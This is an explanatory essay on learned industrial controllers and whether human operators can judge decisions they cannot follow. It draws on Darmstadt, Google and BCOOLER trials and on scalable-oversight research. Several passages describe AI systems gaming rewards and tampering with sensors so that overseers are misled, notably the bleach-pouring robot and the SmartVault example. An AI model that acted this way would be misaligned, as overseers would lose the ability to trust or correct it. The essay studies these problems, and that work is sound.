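# Superhuman controllers whose decisions operators cannot evaluate

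## What industrial controllers decide and how people check them

An industrial controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads sensors and adjusts a physical process, for example by opening a valve, slowing a fan or calling on another power station. Chemical plants, power grids, factories and large buildings depend on such controllers. Most of these controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote and can explain. Over the past decade, research groups and a few companies have also tried learned controllers, which get their behaviour from data or simulated practice. Some of these have used less energy or money than the established practice, occasionally in ways that puzzled the operators in charge. Plant owners and regulators still rely on operators to notice a harmful decision and stop it. Whether operators can do so depends partly on what checks, if any, come between the controller's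 decision and the physical plant.

### The layers of an automated plant

Control engineers divide a plant's automation into layers. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists four: field devices such as sensors and valves, regulatory controls that each manage a single variable, advanced process control that coordinates several variables at once, and production control.

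The regulatory layer keeps quantities such as water temperature at target values, called setpoints, usually with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. The controller computes a correction from the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical rooftop air-conditioning unit. Its valves keep the supply air at 55 °F (13 °C) all year, while the heating setpoint for the rooms is 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 60 °F (16 °C) otherwise.

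PID loops hold the setpoints that the supervisory layer chooses. The choice matters because colder supply air, for example, makes the chiller work harder but lets the fans run slower. In the taxonomy of Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, a learned controller may tune a PID loop, replace the loop, work alongside a model-based optimiser, or write the setpoints and leave the loop alone. The last arrangement is the easiest for an operator because a setpoint appears on screen as a number with a familiar meaning.

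Protection systems, such as relief valves, emergency shutdowns and electrical relays, are separate from the controller. They act when the process crosses one of a few measured limits, whatever the controller is doing, and are not designed to minimize the cost of running the plant. They prevent some disasters, but a wasteful or slowly damaging decision can stay within those limits for years.

The operator watches the process, changes setpoints and takes over when something looks wrong. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* arrange the control hierarchy by time scale, from the manager at the slowest level down to the valves. The operator appears at two of the middle levels, each time next to software that can do the same job. According to the slides, manual control is still common.

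### Rules, models and learned policies

A supervisory layer can choose its setpoints by fixed rules, by calculation from a model, or by a learned policy. A fixed rule might start a boiler when a tank cools below one temperature and stop it above another. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the next action. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules are generally robust. But they cope poorly with a plant whose parts interact and whose goals conflict.

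Model predictive control calculates a plan instead of following a rule. Engineers supply a model of the plant and forecasts of weather, demand or prices. The software computes the best plan for the coming hours, carries out the first step, and recomputes with new measurements. The plan may surprise an operator, but the operator can at least inspect the model, the forecast and the rest of the plan.

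Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to what it does. Engineers first describe the task as a Markov decision process. Lademann and colleagues do this for a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, a controllable storage tank, and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity.

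- The state is what the controller observes. Here it includes six storage temperatures, the demand for heat and electricity, energy prices, and which machines are running.
- The action is what it sets. Every 180 seconds it picks one of three settings for each of four devices: off or one of two temperatures for the heat sources, and discharge, idle or charge for the tank.
- The reward is a score for each step. Here it falls with the cost of gas, electricity and maintenance, and with weighted penalties for faults such as missing the target temperature or switching machines on.
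- A constraint is a limit the controller must respect. A heat and power unit has to run for at least three hours, and the middle of a second, buffer tank has to stay between 45 and 85 °C during production. If the tank leaves that range, the plant's own computer puts the old rules back in charge until it recovers.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At Darmstadt, training ran in a simulator, in episodes of seven simulated days. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, repeatedly tries actions and makes those that turned out better than expected slightly more likely. Training produces a large set of network weights, but no written reasons for the controller's decisions.

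A constraint enforced outside the policy prevents an action, whereas a penalty only lowers the action's reward, so a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues therefore warn that limits written only into the reward are not guaranteed to hold at every step.

### Why an optimiser's choices look strange

Four devices with three settings each give 81 possible actions, and a day holds 480 decisions. The number of possible daily schedules has more than 900 digits, before the three-hour rule excludes some. An engineer who writes rules considers a few dozen situations, and operators tend to repeat what worked last winter. An optimiser compares options by their score, which normally has no term for familiarity, so it ends up choosing combinations that nobody at the plant has tried. Some of these produce real savings, while others exploit an error in the simulator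 or a gap in the reward.

The Darmstadt policy shows how hard it is to tell a sensible strategy from a defect by looking. Unlike the plant's rules, the policy kept the storage tank permanently in use, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never started the second heat and power unit. An operator would have seen the same odd switching whether the strategy was sensible or defective. Lademann and colleagues found that the pattern made some sense, since constant use of the tank gave the system more thermal inertia and kept it stable. They also traced the pattern to defects: the policy had no forecasts, the reward may have supported long-term savings too weakly, and the discount factor gave the future too little weight. As a result, the policy did not take advantage of changing electricity prices, which is a large part of the reason for having a tank.

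Unfamiliar decisions can also cause problems for people who did not choose the software. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers at the American policy institute gave AI tools to more and more of a power grid's operators. Operators with the tools chose from a much wider range of actions, those without them struggled to understand these actions, and the whole grid's performance began to decline. This is a simulation result from a working paper, so it identifies a possible problem without showing how common it would be.

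### What "superhuman" means in this field

In industrial control, "superhuman" usually means that a controller did better than a rule-based baseline on one measure, whereas in games it means beating the best human players. In work published in 2022, Luo and colleagues tested a learned controller called BCOOLER on the cooling plants of two commercial sites, where it saved 9% and 13% of the plants' energy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the comparison was with the building contractor's heuristic controllers. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports savings in the low double digits for data centres, compared with manually configured settings. Neither comparison tests the software against an experienced engineer who has the same data and a few hours to study it.

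How well a controller appears to perform depends as much on the measure as on what it is compared with. Over 90 simulated days, the Darmstadt policy cut operating cost from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and also did better on temperature, efficiency and emissions. It did worse on wear, because the heat and power units ran for an average of 4.4 hours at a time, against 15.6 under the rules. In the real factory, the policy lost most of its advantage. Over three days it cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.3 for the rules, and its average shortfall from the target temperature was 3.5 degrees against 1.1. Only its emissions were slightly lower. Three days in one plant, with different starting temperatures for each controller, are not enough to settle which is better in general, but they do show that superhuman performance in simulation is a weak reason to trust an action one does not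 understand.

### Advice, override and speed

A controller may just suggest actions, which take effect only if a person accepts them. It may instead act by itself while a person watches and can override it by substituting another action. Or it may act too fast for a person to override, so people can only set its limits beforehand and study its record afterwards.

Operators often have less time to judge a proposed action than it seems. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term "Last Time To Decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded power line will disconnect automatically in 20 minutes, and the generator that could relieve it needs 12 minutes to respond, the operator has eight minutes to notice the alarm and judge the proposal.

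In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) find that designers generally place language models above the fast controllers, where the models revise goals and limits every few seconds or minutes while an inner loop keeps the process stable.

| Decision interval | Example | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Fast inner loops (Du and Chan) | Test the design beforehand, read the logs afterwards |
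| Two seconds | Matching drivers to passengers at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*) | Change the settings, watch the totals |
| Three to five minutes | Heating at Darmstadt (Lademann and colleagues), cooling with BCOOLER | Override some actions, but hardly examine each one |
| Minutes to hours | Rerouting trains around an obstruction (Mussi and colleagues) | Compare alternatives, if the emergency allows |
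| A day ahead | Scheduling power stations | Review the plan before it takes effect |

BCOOLER, in the middle of the table, makes 288 decisions a day, each setting a dozen values. A person could in principle stop any of them, so the plant nominally has an override, but nobody could study them all and still do other work.

### Four levels of evaluability

A right to override is useful only to someone who can tell when to use it. Decisions fall into four levels according to how well the operator can judge them:

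1. The operator could have found the decision unaided. Running the heat and power units while electricity is dear, and storing the heat, is an example that anyone with a price list might reach.
2. The operator would not have found it but recognises it as good once shown. An engineer may never have thought of running two chillers at part load in place of one near its limit, yet can check the idea against the makers' efficiency curves.
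3. The operator accepts it only after seeing results. The constant charging and discharging at Darmstadt belongs here, because neither its benefit nor its cost was visible in the action.
4. The operator cannot judge it even then. The results may be too noisy, or the harm may be a worn bearing or a rare failure that no trial of ordinary length would reveal.

The fourth level can arise in ordinary buildings. When a building runs one control strategy for some weeks and then another, changes in weather and occupancy make the two harder to compare. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues call verification the least settled part of comparing control architectures.

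A decision's level also depends on who is checking it, how much time they have and what tools they can use. Mussi and colleagues describe how grid engineers already test their own ideas in simulators before acting. The same simulator can help them recognise that a baffling proposal is good, provided that it models the case correctly and there is time to run it.

Action-level review judges a single decision before or while the controller carries it out, and it can work at the first two levels. At the third level, people can only use outcome-level review, which judges the controller by measured results over many decisions. Railway operators are considering a version of this for highly automated rescheduling, in which supervisors would review the system's performance and adjust its priorities and delay thresholds instead of approving each change. Reviewers using this method don't need to understand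 individual actions, but they find a harmful one only after the harm has begun. Neither kind of review is enough by itself at the fourth level, so engineers also use safety filters, which are simpler components that block any action that would break a limit, and some AI researchers propose debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

### How far learned controllers have reached control rooms

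Most learned controllers for industrial energy systems have run only in simulation, according to Lademann and colleagues. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds confirmed deployments of reinforcement learning in nine domains, mostly online platforms. The only one that involves running a heating, cooling or process plant is the BCOOLER trial. The survey does not count Google's data-centre cooling, because no public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning. It also finds that where companies do use reinforcement learning, it usually controls one narrow component inside an older system. The survey's list is not exhaustive, since *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from a learned policy in a production data centre.

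Electricity companies have adopted AI more widely for other work. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) lists market bidding, plant operations and predictive maintenance among its uses at American generators. Language-model tools for grid operators are at an earlier stage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to evaluate theirs, which has the stated aim of supporting human oversight, in a test control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. New York regulators have nonetheless warned of utilities' "growing dependency" on AI in an audit covered that September by Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026). A month later, an expert quoted in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) said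 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

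## The argument that review weakens as controllers improve

The claim that an operator's override becomes a weaker safeguard as the controller gets better rests on four premises:

1. A better controller gets part of its advantage from decisions that look odd to the people in charge.
2. As the controller improves, harmful decisions make up a smaller share of the odd ones.
3. The harmful decisions that remain are harder for a reviewer to tell apart from good ones.
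4. The reviewer cannot wait for the results, because they come too late, mislead, or leave damage that nobody can undo.

If all four premises hold, an operator who overrides odd decisions will mostly block good ones and miss a growing share of the harmful ones. Premise 2 concerns the base rate of harm among the decisions under review, and premise 3 concerns the reviewer's ability to tell harmful decisions from harmless ones. Neither implies the other, since a controller could make fewer mistakes that are all easy to spot, or just as many that are harder to spot.

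The premise about odd decisions is true of only some controllers. A controller can also beat established practice by doing the familiar thing more precisely, such as holding a temperature within half a degree instead of two, and operators would not find that odd. They may also stop finding a manoeuvre odd after watching it work for a year. The argument therefore applies mainly to controllers that keep departing from practice in new ways, like the Darmstadt policy with its constant charging and discharging.

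### What base rates do to an override

Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions, of which 200 look odd to the operator. Of these odd decisions, 100 are harmful if the controller is weak, but only 2 are if it is strong. The operator flags 80% of the harmful odd decisions and 20% of the harmless ones, and overrides every decision they flag. In the last column of the table, the operator can no longer tell harmful decisions from harmless ones and flags 20% of each. The fractions are averages.

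| | Weak controller | Strong controller, same reviewer | Strong controller, no discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd decisions: harmful, harmless | 100, 100 | 2, 198 | 2, 198 |
| Harmful ones flagged | 80 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Harmless ones flagged | 20 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | about 4% | 1% |

The operator is equally skilled in the first two cases, yet the share of flags that are correct falls from 80% to about 4%. If p is the share of odd decisions that are harmful, h the share of harmful ones flagged and f the share of harmless ones flagged, then the share of flags that are correct is hp / (hp + f(1 − p)). A flag multiplies the odds of harm by h/f, which is 4 here, so it turns even odds into 4 to 1 but 2 to 198 into only 8 to 198. For half the flags to be correct with the strong controller, an operator who still caught 80% of the harmful decisions would have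 to flag fewer than 1 in 100 of the harmless ones.

Most overrides of the strong controller would thus block a good decision. Overriding can still save money, because blocking a good decision may forgo only a few dollars of electricity savings, while allowing a harmful one may wreck a compressor. The operator flags about 25 good decisions for each harmful one, so blocking flagged decisions pays if a harmful decision costs more than 25 times what a good one saves. If it costs more than 396 times as much, the operator should also block the odd decisions they did not flag, which include 0.4 harmful ones and 158.4 harmless ones. The operator's judgement therefore makes a difference only when the cost ratio is between about 25 and 396. Below that range, the best policy is to let every decision through, and above it, to block every odd one.

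For the weak controller, the same calculation gives a range from 0.25 to 4. In both ranges, the top is 16 times the bottom. A better base rate shifts the range towards graver harms without changing that factor, whereas a loss of discrimination shrinks it. When the operator flags 20% of good and bad decisions alike, both ends of the range meet at 99, and there is no cost ratio at which reviewing individual decisions beats a blanket rule. The argument against human review therefore depends much more on the discrimination claim than on the base-rate claim.

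The base-rate claim also depends on "improves" meaning that fewer decisions do harm, which a better score does not guarantee. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. If further training at Darmstadt had lowered costs by starting the heat and power units even more often, the score would have improved while a larger share of the odd decisions did slow damage.

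Base rates are also averages over different conditions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power. On such a day, most of the agent's odd decisions could be harmful, even if only 1% are over the year. A sensor that drifts out of calibration can have this effect, and so can a situation unlike those in training. People have beaten superhuman Go programs by creating such situations. An operator who stopped intervening because of the yearly average would also fail to intervene on days when most of the odd decisions were harmful.

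### Why the remaining mistakes may be harder to see

Correcting a controller can reduce the number of its mistakes while making the remaining ones harder to detect. Suppose operators catch 80 of the weak controller's 100 harmful decisions, and engineers retrain it until those 80 no longer occur. If the operators missed the remaining 20 through inattention, they would catch about 16 of them on another day. If they missed them because nothing on the screen showed the harm, they would catch none, while still flagging a fifth of the harmless decisions.

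*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems carry out safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that these mistakes may not resemble human ones, so experience of colleagues' errors is a poor guide. People judge research largely by reading it, whereas an industrial controller's reward usually comes from meters, but the same selection can still occur. Training removes decisions that score badly on those meters, and the operator mostly watches the same ones, so harm that no meter records is neither trained out nor noticed.

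How far discrimination falls depends on the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and rates them with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points lower can expect to score about one point in eleven games. A player's rating rises with general capability, except on two plateaus, where the player is either too weak to do the task at all or has already mastered it. If the second plateau also exists in plants, then once a controller has mastered a task as simple as keeping one tank full with one valve, becoming more capable gives it no further advantage over its reviewer. Engels fitted the model to games such as Mafia and a debate game, none of which involved a physical process.

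Discrimination also depends on information, and an operator may have information that a far more skilled controller lacks. Suppose a controller is about to energise a line where a repair crew is working, and the crew's permit exists only on paper. The operator who signed the permit will recognise this decision as harmful however good the controller is. As controllers improve, an override remains valuable if it is based on a fact missing from the controller's inputs, but not if it is based only on a feeling that the action looks wrong.

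### From scarce attention to missing knowledge

AI safety researchers first described this problem as a shortage of reviewing time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls it "scalable oversight" and again uses the example of the cleaning robot. The owner wants an office they would be happy with after inspecting it for a few hours, but they cannot do that for every training run, so the robot learns from quick signals such as whether any dirt is visible. One remedy the paper proposes is to show the robot its true reward on only a small fraction of runs and let it learn which quick signals predict that reward. The paper suggests testing this first on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole with the reward visible in a random 10% of runs, and names industrial control as a candidate for later experiments.

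In that version of the problem, careful inspection gives the right answer, but there is too little of it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses a more demanding definition, under which the supervised system may outperform people at most of the skills the task needs. An engineer who spends three more hours on a decision may then be no closer to judging it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

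Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "informed oversight" for what the overseer would need, which is the ability to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the difficulty formally. An overseer B has a utility function U, which measures what B really cares about. An agent A produces an action y and receives a reward B(y), B's estimate of U(y). If A cannot predict any error in that estimate, the action with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility, so training A on the reward is safe in this respect. If A can predict an error, training pushes A towards actions that B overrates.

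For example, suppose that running a pump at a certain speed lowers the electricity bill but cracks a weld a month later, and the operator scores the controller on the bill. If the controller's internal model predicts vibration well enough to imply the crack, the controller has information about U that the score omits, yet that speed still scores better. This could happen even if the operator is the better engineer overall, because what matters is the information each has about this particular action. Giving the operator the same data may not help, because the operator would also have to infer the crack from the vibration readings.

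Many current industrial policies contain less knowledge than this. Trial-and-error training like that at Darmstadt does not require a policy to predict damage such as a cracked weld. When such a policy damages equipment, the more likely reason is that neither the controller nor the operator had information about the damage. Asking the controller better questions would not reveal it, but inspecting the pump might.

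### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the problem of missing knowledge into a story about physical control. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but has no idea how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them. It chooses its actions as follows:

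1. A predictor takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People rate predicted footage according to whether the diamond looks safe, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. A search procedure goes through many sequences of actions, and the vault carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

Some of the sequences are simple enough for the owner to understand, while others are far too complicated. The owner does not need to follow them as long as the footage shows what is really in the room. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce the same footage as one that stops the thief, and the search does not favour sequences that protect the real diamond.

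Christiano and colleagues suggest that the information is probably somewhere inside the predictor, because it could hardly forecast the footage correctly without taking the tampering into account. They consider training another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, and two very different reporters would get those right: a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's information into human terms, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and then the human simulator is wrong. If the people who label the simple cases make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better in training, because it reproduces those mistakes. An operator who asks an explanation tool whether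 a boiler is safe could get either kind of answer and would have no easy way to tell which.

More sensors would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) presents small computer programs in which this happens. The vault is a list of objects, and the three measurements are its greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents. In one example, a robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, while other lines of the program falsify the shine and the printout, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, instead proposes detecting when the diamond appears on camera for something other than the normal reason.

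The problem is narrower than an inability to follow a controller's actions, because operators may still understand the outcome. In the online discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Ajeya Cotra explains that the thief's technology may be beyond human understanding, provided that people can still understand that the diamond has left the room. Plant operators are often in this position, since they may be unable to follow a sequence of valve movements but know what a cracked tank is.

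The report presents the SmartVault as a simplified caricature, and a cooling controller that writes a dozen setpoints cannot put a picture in front of a camera. Sensors can still give good readings in bad conditions for more ordinary reasons. If a room's only thermometer hangs beside an air vent, training that scores a policy on that thermometer will favour cooling the air around the vent, regardless of the temperature at the other end of the room.

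### Whether checking is easier than finding

If people could easily check a controller's decisions, it would matter little that they could not have come up with those decisions themselves. Many problems are easier to check than to solve. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, extends the principle to academic research in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Christiano also holds that checking is generally easier than finding. John Wentworth disagrees, and his best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is that this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between their views of AI.

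Wentworth's side accepts that some properties are easy to check, but denies that these include everything people care about. A buyer can confirm that a refrigerator gets cold and still fail to notice a poor design. The usual reply is that noticing the flaw is still easier than designing a better refrigerator. Another example is that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will. Christiano's side answers that the reviewer can reject any program that is hard to check and ask for another.

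Both sides of the argument can use power grids as an example. Suppose a controller proposes to relieve an overloaded line by opening and closing some of 30 circuit breakers, which changes the routes electricity can take. There are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion. To check one, an engineer enters the new layout and the power supplied and drawn at each point. In a common approximation, the computer solves one set of linear equations for the voltage angle θ at each point, and the flow from point i to point j is then (θᵢ − θⱼ)/x, where x is the reactance of the line between them. If the computer takes 10 milliseconds to check the proposal, it would take about four months to check every combination.

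The operator also needs to know whether the grid would survive a failure after the switching. On a network of 1,000 lines, testing the loss of each line takes 10 seconds. Testing every pair takes nearly 500,000 calculations, or about 83 minutes, and an operator with an overloaded line may have eight minutes to act. Other consequences cannot be calculated from the layout, such as whether the plan will wear out a breaker, leave the network awkwardly arranged for tomorrow's peak, or prompt a neighbouring operator to do something unexpected. Christiano's view fits the plan's immediate power flows, while Wentworth's fits the same plan's later consequences.

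The disagreement is partly about how easy checking has to be. Even here, checking a plan is easier than finding one, because testing every pair in one layout takes much less work than testing every pair in a billion. But the operator needs checking to be easy enough to finish in eight minutes. Another difficulty is that the controller has searched for plans that score well. If the check uses the same simulator as the search, any error in the simulator will make some bad plans look good in both.

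Grid operators could avoid this problem by refusing every plan that is hard to check, but they would lose whatever savings those plans would have brought. Christiano illustrates the choice with an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up a large class of designs. A talk on using AI for alignment research, *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, takes an intermediate position and places the most hope in work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. On a grid, the calculated flows give operators something close to a proof, but they can check a plan's later consequences only by experiment.

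### Whether to obey the better controller

One response is that people should stop reviewing a controller once it is clearly better than they are. The earlier example partly supports this. With the weak controller, 20 harmful decisions get through even after review, while the strong one makes only 2 with no review at all. Review would reduce those 2 to 0.4, but would also block about 40 good decisions. In a plant where a bad decision wastes a little electricity, the operator should not review the strong controller's decisions.

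The comparison changes if the strong controller's rare mistakes are more serious. If each does more than ten times as much harm as one of the weak controller's, the strong controller without review does more harm than the weak controller with it. The example also assumes the figure of 2 in 200, but a plant owner has to estimate it from results that may include none of the rare failures. Obeying the controller therefore still depends on someone having reviewed its outcomes, and on conditions staying close to those during the review.

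A rule of always obeying the controller would also discard information that only the operator has, such as the crew's paper permit. A more defensible rule is to trust the controller's judgement in ordinary conditions and intervene when there is a specific reason to think its information is wrong or incomplete. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, suggest a similar rule for AI agents in general: widen an agent's authority only where there is evidence that, among other things, failures can be detected and safely recovered from. They offer this as a heuristic and do not claim to have measured its effect.

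### When results can replace judgement

The argument fails when its last premise is false, which happens when results arrive quickly, reflect what people care about, and are easy to reverse. The operator can then let the controller try an odd decision, check the result, and undo it if necessary. Raising the chilled-water setpoint by one degree in an office building usually meets these conditions. The rooms warm slowly, the operator can check the result using independent thermometers and occupants' reports, and lowering the setpoint again restores the old conditions.

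Reversibility limits the harm a mistake can do. With the strong controller, the operator's flags were worth acting on only if a harmful decision did at least 25 times as much harm as a good one did good. If the operator can undo a harmful decision within the hour, the harm may fall well below that threshold, and the best policy is to let the odd decisions through. The operator's inability to tell the harmful ones from the good ones beforehand then does little damage. Harm must also appear quickly and be measured accurately, because nobody reverses a decision whose harm has not appeared or whose readings look fine.

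*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* applies this idea to machines that learn by trying things. A small drone far above the ground can experiment freely, since a person or another program has time to rescue it. The paper also describes a stricter method, which uses a trusted policy and a model of the environment to determine which actions are recoverable. The drone may then dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy can still pull it out. Checking whether the plant can recover from an action is often easier than checking whether the action is good. But the method requires a fallback that works from wherever the controller has taken the plant, and a model good enough to show that it does.

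Handing the decision to a person is less reliable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that the agent may act too often or too fast for people to judge, so it would have to recognise for itself which actions are risky enough to refer. It would also need something safe to do while it waited, as a drone can hover. A power grid controller may have no such option, because an overloaded line keeps heating up.

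Actions that are reversible one at a time can also add up to a permanent effect. Each start of a heat and power unit at Darmstadt is easy to reverse by switching the unit off, but the wear from hundreds of extra starts stays in the engine.

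## Cooling and chemical plants: what operators saw when learned controllers took over

Google's data centres, two cooling plants in commercial buildings, a Japanese chemical plant and a fleet of high-altitude balloons have run under learned controllers. The people involved report that the controllers often made unexpected decisions, and nearly all the ones they describe turned out well. But these accounts come from the companies that built, sold or bought the controllers, and those companies had little reason to publicise a strange decision that turned out badly. The accounts are therefore better evidence of how operators reacted than of how often the controllers did harm.

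### Google's data centres

A data centre's cooling plant removes heat from the servers with pumps, fans, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines). When Google began using machine learning to model this equipment, it had no plans to let the software run the plant. Joe Kava, Google's head of data centres, wanted engineers to keep reviewing the software's recommendations, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*.

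In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI research company, introduced a system that recommended cooling settings for data centre operators to apply. Google (2016) announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators also complained that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. On this account, operators stopped approving each action because the work was tedious, even though they could often see the sense of the advice.

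Every five minutes, the 2018 system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that also satisfies the safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- Software continuously monitors the plant for breaches of the safety constraints.
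- If the AI system breaches one, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
- Control passes over smoothly, so that the switch does not jolt the equipment.
- The AI software checks its chosen actions against a list of constraints that operators defined, and the local control system checks them again against its own list.
- The cloud software and the physical plant stay in constant communication.
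- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- The older rules and heuristics take over whenever the plant leaves AI control.
- Operators can override the AI system at any time.

Only the human override depends on a person judging the controller's decisions. The other mechanisms work just as well when nobody understands the controller's actions, but they mainly guard against exceeded limits, lost connections and uncertain predictions, not waste.

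When the controller first took direct control, the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had historically. About nine months later, they used around 30% less. Google had deliberately confined the controller to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. Because the comparison is with past performance, differences in weather or equipment could account for part of the improvement.

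Dan Fuenffinger, an operator who had worked extensively with the controller, told Gamble and Gao that he was amazed to see it use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. During a tornado watch at a Midwestern site, the controller changed the settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive. According to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), closer scrutiny showed that this was the right way to save energy in those conditions.

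Peter Pellerzi, a senior Google engineer, describes a similar experience in a later Google podcast, *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*. He would watch the controller start to turn down a chiller and wonder, "what is it doing?" Then it would raise the fan and pump speeds slightly, which gave the same cooling for less power. It had started early because it was using a two-hour weather forecast. An operator who overrode the controller when it turned down the chiller would have stopped a good plan before seeing the rest of it.

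These decisions were at the second level of evaluability, where people recognise a decision as good once someone shows it to them. Pellerzi began at the third level, because the controller's first step made sense to him only after he saw what it did next.

### The DeepMind–Trane trials

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, but in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) call their own algorithm similar to that controller. The label matters little to an operator, who in either case sees only the top-ranked option from a very large search.

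Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, tested their BCOOLER controller at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each plant cools water, which then cools the air in the buildings. Chillers move heat from this water into a separate loop of condenser water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chooses a dozen settings for this equipment:

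1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy its action constraints, which are limits on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes. They also predict the highest or lowest value of each sensor reading that has a limit.
3. For a reading with an upper limit u, the software discards any combination for which μ + σ > u, where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. If the limit is 45°F, an average prediction of 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.5°F is too risky.
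4. From the remaining combinations, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of cases, it instead tries a combination that looks promising but uncertain, in order to learn from it.

About 14 of the controller's 288 daily decisions were experiments, so an operator who saw an odd setting couldn't tell from the setting alone whether it was a clever saving, an experiment or a mistake. The engineers also retrained the networks every day, so the controller's behavior could change while operators were still getting used to it.

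The networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead, so they cannot predict harms that appear later. Luo and colleagues did not leave some slower decisions to the networks. Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, because a chiller should not switch on and off more than once every two hours. BCOOLER did not control the order in which the chillers started at all, because the order's effects on each chiller's share of the running time build up over weeks.

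Luo and colleagues measured the savings by running each plant with BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller on alternate days for three months. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER's savings of 9% and 13% come from this comparison. It also kept the readings within their limits about as often as the rules did. Trane had tuned the rules beforehand, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger. BCOOLER did best in cool weather and at low load, when the machines had spare capacity and it had more choices.

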